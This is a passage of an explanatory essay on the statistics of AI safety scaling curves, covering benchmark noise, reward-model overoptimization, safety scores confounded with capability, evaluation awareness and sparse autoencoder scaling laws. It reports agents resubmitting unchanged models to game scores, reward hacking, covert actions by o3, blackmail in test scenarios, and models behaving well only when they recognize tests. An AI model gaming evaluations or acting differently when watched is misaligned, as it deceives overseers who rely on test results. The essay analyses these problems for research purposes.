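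The benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples, with at least 25 in each, counting underlying scenarios rather than reworded copies. A perfect score on 200 examples still allows a failure rate of 1.5 percent. The team also hand-checked the labels on roughly 25 examples per benchmark. If all 25 are right, up to 11 percent of the labels could still be wrong at 95 percent confidence, so the check would often miss an error rate high enough to produce a plateau like the one above.

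Each reported score was also the best of roughly 150 methods, which biases it upward, as the paper notes. If 150 equally good methods each had a standard error of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points above its true value on average. Some agents exploited this noise by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 attempts that the team flagged as cheating.

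The pass mark for the capability check also hid drops in instruction following. A method passed if it showed no clear drop on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and all ten reported methods passed. But instruction-following scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. With 200 prompts, the check could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say that it rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

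The main finding that the methods help still holds. The top method beat the untrained model on a separate benchmark in all ten cases, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But ten wins out of ten is a poor basis for estimating a trend, because the count is already at its maximum and can't show further improvement.

### Forecasts of test scores

Capability researchers have tried to forecast bounded scores for longer than safety researchers have, and with more data. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2025) examines where predictability is lost between pretraining loss and accuracy on multiple-choice tests. It uses five model families and twelve benchmarks, and follows each question through every step of the scoring. The first step takes the logarithm of the probability that a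 model gives the correct answer, out of everything it could write. Exponentiating this gives an ordinary probability. Dividing that by the total probability of the listed answers gives the correct answer's share. The question is scored as correct if that share is the largest.

On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute across a model family for about 90 percent of questions. Converting the log-probability to an ordinary probability changed nothing, because the correlation used only the ranking of the models. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed answers reduced the share of questions with such a high correlation to 40 percent, and scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced it further.

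The loss came from the probabilities on the wrong options rather than from the bound alone, since probabilities between 0 and 1 tracked compute as well as their logarithms did. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model is right, but if one of them has 0.6, it is wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude. These fluctuations do not cancel out when researchers average over questions, because accuracy depends on which option has the highest probability.

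Some safety metrics have the same structure. Askell and colleagues, for example, counted how often a model gave the better of two replies a higher probability, a score that depends on the worse reply as much as the better one. Taking the logarithm of such a score cannot recover the information lost in the comparison. Recording both probabilities for each pair would preserve more of it.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study closely fit a simple formula relating score to pretraining loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction, or jumped suddenly after a flat stretch.

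The 39 percent figure comes from a single earlier study, so it should not be taken as a general success rate. The paper's comparison with another study shows how much the setup matters. On one set of commonsense questions, scores rose and fell in the earlier study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer choices and different models. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend disappeared in the study whose models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may eventually make such forecasts reliable, but they advise researchers to check that the trend is predictable in their own setting before relying on it.

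Others have had more success by building the limits into the formula. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for correct answers. They measured the pass rate $R$ on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from training, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted a saturating curve:

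$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

The pass rate starts at $R_0$ and approaches a ceiling $A$ as compute $C$ grows. It has risen halfway from $R_0$ to $A$ when compute reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. If $R$ is the share of tests the model passes, the invented example also follows this formula, with $R_0 = 0$, $A = 1$, $C_{\text{mid}} = 1$ and $B = 0.434$.

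In their largest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, the team fitted the saturating curve to the first 50,000 hours of processor time, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The pass rate leveled off near 0.65. The saturating curve put the ceiling at 0.645, while a power law fitted to the same data put it at 1.0. When the team left out more of the early data, the power law's estimate fell to 0.74 and the saturating curve's stayed the same. The team searched for the saturating curve's ceiling only between 0.45 and 0.80, which ruled out an estimate of 1.0, but the best value was well inside that range, so the restriction probably made little difference.

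The ceiling depended on the training recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. So a plateau in a safety study may not be a limit of the technique. The shape of the curve also can't show whether the labels caused the plateau. The mislabeled version of the invented example fits Khatri and colleagues' formula perfectly, with $R_0 = 0.02$ and $A = 0.98$, but a technique that really stopped at 98 percent could produce the same points.

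*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the saturating formula with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling and would eventually predict pass rates above 100 percent. Both fit the data with an average $R^2$ above 0.99. Forecasts up to twice the fitted compute, a modest extrapolation, were reliable in mathematics and on average scores but varied more on coding and planning. The plateau usually appears only late in training, at budgets that most researchers cannot reach, so earlier data barely help to tell the two formulas apart.

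### When a power law in failures is legitimate

Much of this trouble goes away if researchers plot the logarithm of the failure rate. The logarithm has no lower bound, even though the rate can't fall below zero, so a technique can follow a straight line on this scale for as long as anyone can count its failures. Saturation at 99 percent safe is then partly a result of the choice of axis. This is the best defense of safety power laws against the objection that their metrics are bounded.

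The mathematics supports it. When compute is far above $C_{\text{mid}}$, Khatri and colleagues' formula is approximately $R = A - D/C^{B}$, where $D$ is a constant. The failure rate $1 - R$ is then

$$p = (1 - A) + \frac{D}{C^{B}}$$

With a ceiling of 1, this is a pure power law, and with a lower ceiling it is a power law plus a floor, the form Hoffmann and colleagues used for loss. In the invented example, the failure rate approaches a power law with exponent −0.434 as failures become rare.

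Pretraining loss also uses the logarithm of a bounded quantity, the probability of the true next token, so accepting the logarithm there but rejecting it for failure rates would be inconsistent.

But loss takes the logarithm for each token and then averages, while a failure curve averages over prompts and then takes the logarithm. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each of 99 prompts and a 10 percent chance on one more. The average failure rate is 0.1 percent, nearly all of it from that one prompt. Training that cuts the failure probability on each of the other 99 prompts tenfold greatly improves the average logarithm but leaves the failure rate almost unchanged. The failure rate is the better guide to harm here, but it depends on a few prompts and is harder to measure. Every token provides a loss value, whereas most safety trials end without a failure and add little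 information.

Fitting a power law to failure rates therefore requires enough trials at the point with the lowest rate. With $k$ observed failures, the standard error of $\ln p$ is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so 25 failures determine the rate to within about 20 percent. In the invented example, roughly 1,400 prompts are needed to observe 25 failures at a failure rate of 1.8 percent, and 10,000 at 0.25 percent. Each further tenfold increase in compute multiplies the required number of prompts by about 2.7. Researchers can avoid measuring very low rates by instead plotting the effort needed to reach a fixed rate.

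The logarithm of zero is undefined, so tests with no failures cannot be fitted on a log scale. Leaving them out biases the curve upward. If the true failure rate is 0.25 percent, for example, tests of 500 prompts with at least one failure show an average rate of about 0.35 percent. Fitting the formula to the counts of passes and failures is better, because a test without failures then still counts as evidence of a low rate.

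The labels must also be accurate, and more so as failures become rarer. At a true rate of 0.25 percent, false alarms on just one prompt in 4,000 add a tenth to the measured rate. Every false alarm is among the recorded failures, which are few when the rate is low, so rereading them all by hand can remove the artificial floor without checking the thousands of passes. Missed failures would remain, but they distort the slope only if the share the grader misses changes with scale.

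The hardest condition to satisfy is that the kind of failure stays the same. Suppose the invented technique has no effect on a second kind of failure, which starts at 0.02 percent and doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Over the first five budgets, the total failure rate is 50.0, 26.9, 12.0, 4.9 and 2.1 percent. The last figure is only 0.3 percentage points above the original example, a difference that a test of 500 prompts could not detect. Over the next two budgets, the total falls to 1.3 percent and then rises to 1.5 percent, while the original curve predicts 0.67 and 0.25 percent.

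Separate curves for each kind of failure could have revealed the second kind in time, if the researchers had known which kinds to separate and had run enough trials to see a rate of 0.02 percent double. No transformation of the total would have revealed it. Chen and colleagues partly separated failures in their jailbreak benchmarks by disguising harmful requests in three ways and scoring each one separately. A model that recognizes the tests and behaves well only during them would still look safe on all three scores.

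## When the measured quantity is not the property of interest

A researcher can run enough trials, check every label and choose a sensible axis but still measure the wrong thing, because safety curves plot a proxy for how a model will behave in use. Pretraining laws plot the quantity that training minimizes.

### From score to deployment

A safety curve describes only how a test score changes. Using that score to predict a model's behavior in deployment takes two inferences, first from the score to what the model did during the test, and then from what it did to what it will do in deployment.

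The inference from score to test behavior can fail even when every label is right. In R-Judge, a safety benchmark for AI agents, a model reads records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Of the 571 records, 52.7 percent are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

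$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.690$$

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that labeling every record unsafe earns a higher F1 than five of the 21 models they scored, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. F1 could therefore rise with model size just because larger models label more records of every kind unsafe.

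Test results may not hold in deployment because conditions differ. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety emerges from interactions between systems, users and contexts. It gives the example that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot. If a larger model fails half as often but each failure does ten times the damage, the failure rate improves while the expected harm grows fivefold.

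### Optimization against a proxy reward

The best-measured example is reward-model overoptimization, in which a reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the replies falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a way to plot both in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of replies. They then optimized a language model's replies against a proxy and recorded both models' scores.

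They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ replies and the proxy picks its favorite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Either way, the team measured how far the replies had moved from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, and defined the distance

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

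where $\pi$ is the optimized model and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ the original one. The square root is there because, for small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so picking from 1,000 replies gives 5.9 nats and a distance of 2.4.

The gold score $R$, set to zero for the original model, followed a different formula for each method:

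$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

In the best-of-$n$ formula, $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of distance $d$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that gain shrinks as $d$ grows. The slope of the gold score is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the peak is at $d = 5$. The table also includes an idealized proxy score that rises in proportion to $d$.

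| Distance $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Replies to choose from | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 64 | about $10^{28}$ | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | about $10^{44}$ | 10 | 0 |

At $d = 10$ the proxy score is at its highest, but the replies are no better than the original model's. Even someone with access to the gold score could miss this by extrapolating from small distances. A power law fitted to the gold scores at distances 1, 2 and 3 matches each to within 3 percent, but it predicts a gold score of 5.4 at $d = 10$.

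The best-of-$n$ experiments stopped at 60,000 replies, or about 10 nats, which is too few to reach the peak in this example. Reinforcement learning moves a model much further. Its formula peaks where $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, at a distance of about 4.5 when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$. The constants of the two formulas are not interchangeable, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

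This is an unusually good scaling law. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data on up to 1,000 replies and then tested it at 60,000, so the test was a true advance prediction. The constant $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger reward models were harder to exploit. But the law describes the gold score, which exists only because the researchers built a stand-in for human judgment. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the one a developer can see.

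Part of the gap between the scores is ordinary noise. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for lucky noise, and the expected gold gain is the fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of the proxy gain. Noise with a third of the gold score's variance leaves three quarters of the gain. That makes progress slower than it looks but never reverses it, so something else must explain the fall. Gao and colleagues mostly blame replies unlike any the proxy saw in training. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

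A worse problem arises when the model being trained actively manipulates the proxy, but they did not expect their models to be capable of this. If later models are, the fitted laws may break down, so the paper advises caution in extrapolating. It also does not cover any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

Later work found the same pattern in other methods. Some developers now train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic fit in the KL divergence. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer, which is another proxy. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that overoptimization persists whether developers use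 reinforcement learning, train directly on preference data or select among finished replies.

Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the amount of preference data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their simplified model, the true quality of replies is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the expected gain from optimization cannot exceed

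$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that a given reply is relevant to the prompt. The term with $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the best of that many draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$ above the average. With $pM = 100$ the limit is $3.3\sigma$, and 100 times the data raises it only to $4.5\sigma$. The divergence worth allowing rises only from 5.3 to 9.9 nats. Optimizing beyond that adds no guaranteed room for improvement and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

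Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With clean labels, the highest gold gain followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones, the $R^2$ was 0.95 to 0.96. For the smallest proxy, plain $\ln M$ fitted about as well. The experiments involved no human preferences or policy training, and the team located each peak by consulting the gold model, whereas a developer would have to know when to stop without it.

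A lab can overoptimize a safety benchmark without training on it. Chen and colleagues kept the best-scoring of about 150 training methods, which is also best-of-$n$ selection against a proxy.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety score can also rise without anyone optimizing it, because it depends on the same skills as other tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this is. They collected models' scores on about a dozen tests of general ability, put them on a common scale, and found the weighted sum on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in scores among chat models, and its correlation with the logarithm of training compute was 0.96 among pretrained models.

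They then ranked the models by this capability score and by each safety benchmark, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 when the rankings agree exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The table gives results from the paper's preprint for up to 26 chat models. In the preprint, Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher means safer.

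| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for oversight experiments | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
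| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when facts are missing | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The ability tests correlated with one another at an average of 0.68, and by that standard the top four benchmarks are hard to distinguish from tests of ability. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study, reports that around half of the benchmarks were highly correlated with ability. TruthfulQA scores would probably rise with model size in any series of ordinary models, whatever safety technique their developer used.

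The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of property. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Across chat models, calibration had a correlation of 0.96 with plain accuracy when measured by the Brier score, a common penalty for wrong probabilities, but only 0.20 when measured by the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The sign of a correlation also depends on which direction the test is scored. For a test of power-seeking in text adventures, the conference version of the paper reports a correlation of 0.46 and the preprint reports −0.46. Because the magnitudes match, the two versions probably scored the same behavior in opposite directions.

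Readers raised two good objections to the method. A commenter called nostalgebraist pointed out that correlation ignores the size of an improvement. If scores rise from 90.0 to 90.5 percent in exact order of model ability, the rank correlation is 1, but the gain is too small to present the larger model as a safety advance. Another commenter noted that newer models are more capable and have usually also had more safety training, so a correlation may partly reflect that training. A coauthor of the study accepted that the correlations are not causal and depend on which models are included. He defended them as a starting point for asking which safety problems will persist with scale, preferably within one class of models.

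A high correlation with general ability can be good news if the benchmark captures something important, because scaling may then solve much of the problem. Ren and colleagues recommend developing techniques that strengthen such correlations. On a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, the correlation was −0.25 for pretrained models and 0.55 for chat models. Chat training seems to have reversed the trend, so that the risk fell as ability rose.

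Wang and colleagues, who are independent researchers, tested the link again on safety benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. The result depended heavily on the metric. On R-Judge, F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, the exam-question benchmark, but the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe correlated at only 0.16. The latter correlation had been 0.85 on the first nine models. A strong trade-off between two benchmarks also appeared early, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it disappeared at 18 models (0.02). When the team drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

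Wang and colleagues also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. More capable models did worse among the first 21 (−0.44), but the link was weaker across 40 models (−0.16) and averaged close to zero among models from the same developer. Models of similar ability from different developers often differed in safety. These analyses were all exploratory, and they did not retest the benchmarks in the table above. The results suggest that the confounding affects only some metrics, and that a handful of models is too few to tell which.

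A model can also score as safe because it is too weak to complete a harmful task. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks in the study, gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the top score among 18 models, 0.89, and the second-lowest score on a test of graduate-level science. It may have refused the harmful tasks, or it may have tried and failed.

### Different risks under one average

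A single curve can combine behaviors that move in different directions. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, developed a way to separate them. If the error on each of two kinds of test follows a power law in compute, $E_1 = a_1 C^{-b_1}$ and $E_2 = a_2 C^{-b_2}$, their ratio is also a power law:

$$\frac{E_2}{E_1} = \frac{a_2}{a_1}\,C^{\,b_1 - b_2}$$

The constant in front gives the initial gap, and the exponent determines whether the gap grows. With $b_1 = 0.08$ and $b_2 = 0.05$, a 100-fold increase in compute cuts the first error by 31 percent and the second by 21 percent. Their average also falls, but the ratio of the second error to the first grows by 15 percent.

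Held and colleagues trained 255 models on three collections of text, with compute varying by a factor of 100. In one collection, as compute grew, the loss on humanities questions went from 29 percent above the loss on science and engineering questions to within 5 percent of it. By contrast, Nigerian and Sri Lankan English lagged further behind American English with more compute, although loss fell for every variety of English tested.

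The team then used 154 sets of questions about risky behavior and recorded the average probability that a model gave to the risky answer. For questions about self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication, this probability rose with compute. For scheming and resisting correction, it stayed flat or fell, with slopes between +0.02 and −0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. A plot of the average over all 154 sets would hide this difference.

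The curves plot the probabilities that small pretrained models assign to written answers, and these models take no actions. The flat curve for scheming is therefore weak evidence about what a large, fully trained agent would do. The rising curves are weak evidence for the same reason, but they show that a developer who tracks only a combined risk score could miss a category that is getting worse.

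### Models that recognize tests

Even a score for one well-defined behavior is weak evidence of how a model will behave in deployment if the model acts differently when it recognizes a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, studied it with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or breaking a restriction. Across a broad set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

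But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common and that its absence made them more common. The researchers could not rule out that test awareness accounted for part of the thirtyfold drop.

An invented example shows how this could affect a scaling curve. Suppose that models of every size misbehave in 10 percent of the situations they take to be real and in 1 percent of those they recognize as tests. Suppose also that they never mistake real use for a test, and that larger models recognize more tests.

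| Model size | Tests recognized | Measured failure rate | Failure rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 30% | 7.3% | 10% |
| 100 | 50% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 3.7% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1.9% | 10% |

The measured rate falls by almost four fifths, but the models are no safer. More model sizes, more prompts and better labels would only make the misleading curve more precise.

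Researchers can try to correct for this by discarding the runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test, but this works only if the model writes down that it has recognized the test. Suppose the largest model in the example does so in half of the runs in which it recognizes the test. Discarding those runs leaves 55 percent of the total, with 10 percent in which the model took the test for real and 45 percent in which it recognized the test silently. The failure rate in the remaining runs is $(0.10 \times 10 + 0.45 \times 1)/0.55$, or 2.6 percent, still far below the 10 percent in deployment.

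More realistic tests would help more, because models would recognize a smaller share of them as tests. Researchers would still have to measure that share at every scale, since larger models may recognize tests that today's models do not.

### Pretraining loss is a proxy too

Defenders of safety curves can fairly reply that pretraining laws also measure a proxy. Pretraining loss stands in for usefulness, but scores on many individual tasks do not follow it predictably. If an imperfect proxy was good enough to justify enormous training runs, it may seem unfair to reject safety curves for using one.

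However, researchers and users have checked the link between loss and usefulness extensively. Held and colleagues fitted a curve from loss to accuracy on MMLU using their own models, then found that it also predicted the accuracy of three model families from other developers. They had to choose the answer format carefully, because compute explained only 28 percent of the variation in loss when models answered with a letter, but 61 percent when the answer included the full text of the option. People also use models for many unrelated purposes and notice when code does not run or a translation makes no sense. If loss had stopped tracking usefulness, developers would have learned of failures across many of these uses at once.

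Pretraining loss is also harder to exploit than a reward model. The loss is measured on text that people wrote independently of the model, so the model doesn't affect which text is scored. A reward model scores replies that the language model produces, so optimization can find replies that the reward model overrates.

Safety failures differ in how often anyone finds out about them. Suppose a model handles a million requests a day, gives wrong code in 2 percent of them, and users notice half of these errors. The developer could then observe 10,000 failures a day, enough to detect even a small change in quality almost immediately. Now suppose the same model secretly sabotages one request in a million, and only one case in 100 is discovered. The developer would learn of about four cases a year. If a safety technique halved the rate, that number would fall to about two, and the developer could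 not tell the improvement from chance.

Many safety failures are common and visible. Users quickly notice when a model refuses harmless requests, and people who get past its restrictions often publish how they did it. For failures like these, developers can check a safety curve against experience after release, much as they can with a pretraining law. The objection is strongest for rare sabotage and deception, where a developer may get no warning before serious harm.

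Agreement between independent tests can partly check whether they measure the intended property. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found that models' AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 (95 percent interval 0.17 to 0.97) with their resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test. This is reasonable evidence that both tests measure willingness to comply with harmful requests. However, a model that recognized both as tests could do well on them and still behave differently in use.

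## Sparse autoencoders: clean reconstruction curves and weak practical results

Reading a model's internal activations might reveal misbehavior that the model hides during tests. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became a popular tool for this in 2024, and their scaling curves were unusually clean. When researchers tried SAEs on practical tasks in 2025, simpler methods usually did as well or better.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

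For each token, every layer of a language model produces an activation, a list of a few thousand numbers. Single numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers look for meaning in combinations of them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from two hypotheses. The first is that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations. The second is that a model can represent more concepts than an activation has numbers by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If both are true and only a few concepts apply to any one token, each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a very large set.

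An SAE is a small network that tries to learn this list. Its encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into an activity $f_i$ for each of a large number of components, which papers call features or latents. Most of the activities are zero. The decoder multiplies each activity by that component's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and adds up the results, together with a constant vector $\mathbf{b}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

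Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize the average, over many activations, of

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, which pushes the SAE to use few components at a time. With $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, a component with an activity of 0.5 and a direction of length 1 adds 0.05 to the penalty, so using it lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.05. Some SAEs have no penalty and instead keep only the $k$ most active components, setting the rest to zero.

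After training an SAE, researchers try to work out what a component represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. One component in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, even though Templeton and colleagues had trained the SAE only on text. Others responded to deception, sycophancy or security flaws in code. The team warned against reading too much into these components, because a model that represents the concept of lying does not necessarily lie.

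Neither term of the loss measures whether a component is meaningful to a person. Researchers hope that meaningful concepts are also the most efficient building blocks for activations, so that an SAE trained to rebuild activations from few components will find them.

### The 2024 curves

The best-known SAE scaling laws come from OpenAI. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-4's activations. The largest had 16 million components and was trained on 40 billion tokens. The team measured normalized error, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 0.3 means the SAE misses 30 percent of the variation.

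For the lowest error at a given amount of training compute, Gao and colleagues fitted

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is compute as a fraction of what GPT-4's pretraining used. The table gives the formula's values at both ends of the plot's labeled range, in the middle, and far beyond it.

| Compute, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
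| One billionth | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| One ten-millionth | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| One hundred-thousandth | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| All of it (extrapolated) | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 18 percent of the reducible error, compared with about 30 percent for pretraining loss under the Chinchilla constants. Halving the reducible error takes about 3,800 times the compute. All but the smallest SAEs followed this trend over several orders of magnitude.

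The team also trained SAEs until they stopped improving, and fitted the error to both the number of components $n$ and the number active at once, $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50\,+\,0.26\ln k\,-\,0.017\ln n\,-\,0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32\,-\,0.085\ln k}$$

For any fixed $k$, the first term is a power law in $n$ with exponent $-(0.017 + 0.042\ln k)$, and the second is a floor. The next table shows what the constants imply, though its last column lies beyond the law's plotted range.

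| Active components | Exponent for $n$ | Floor | Error with 65,536 components | Error with 1,048,576 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 128 | −0.22 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 512 | −0.28 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Adding components therefore helps more when the SAE can use more of them at once. The law holds only while $k$ is small compared with the activation's number of dimensions. Once $k$ approaches that number, reconstruction becomes trivial, because that many directions can add up to almost any vector. The floors in this fit are about twice the 0.09 in the compute formula, so the floor is much less certain than the downward trend.

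In the same paper as the clean curves, Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the language model under study. With $k$ held constant, larger models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error, and the exponent was worse. This unfavorable result comes close to measuring how the resources needed for safety grow with model size, although the comparison holds reconstruction error fixed instead of a level of safety.

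The OpenAI laws describe a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the network. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted similar laws to 844 public SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The exponent for the number of components varied widely between layers. It started high, fell to a low in the middle layers, and peaked again near five-sixths of the way through, where it came within about 0.03 of OpenAI's value. If GPT-4 has the same pattern, a law from OpenAI's layer would overstate how much extra components help in the middle of the network. However, most layers had SAEs of only two widths, so each of their exponents is just the slope between two points, and the amount of training also differed between widths.

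Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used scaling laws for a narrower purpose, to choose training settings, including how to divide a compute budget between more components and more training steps. In smaller runs, loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, and the best number of components grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these trends to set the number of steps for an SAE with 34 million components and to narrow the range of learning rates. The larger SAEs reached lower losses, as predicted.

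But many of the added components never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The inactive share was 2 percent in the SAE with 1 million components, 35 percent in the one with 4 million and 65 percent in the one with 34 million. The largest SAE therefore had 32 times as many components as the smallest but only about 11 times as many active ones. Gao and colleagues later reduced the inactive share to 7 percent in their largest SAE by changing the training method.

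### Warnings in the original papers

Both teams wrote that low loss was not their ultimate goal. Templeton and colleagues called loss a "useful proxy" because SAEs with low loss tended to have interpretable components, but they had little confidence that it was the best proxy. They chose it partly because there was no gold-standard measure of an SAE's quality.

The OpenAI paper goes further and calls its own compute curve "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. People use a language model for its predictions but an SAE for its components, and reconstruction error is not a fair way to compare SAEs of different sizes. Picking one component out of 65,536 conveys 16 bits of information, while picking one out of 1,048,576 conveys 20. A larger SAE can therefore describe each activation in more detail with the same number of active components, so its error would fall even if its components were no more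 meaningful.

Gao and colleagues therefore added other tests, and larger SAEs generally did better on most of them. One test checked whether any single SAE component could separate the two classes in each of 61 classification tasks, such as telling positive from negative sentiment. SAE components beat individual channels, the raw numbers in an activation, but few people would use a single channel as a classifier in practice. The usual method is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the channels, and it was much harder to beat.

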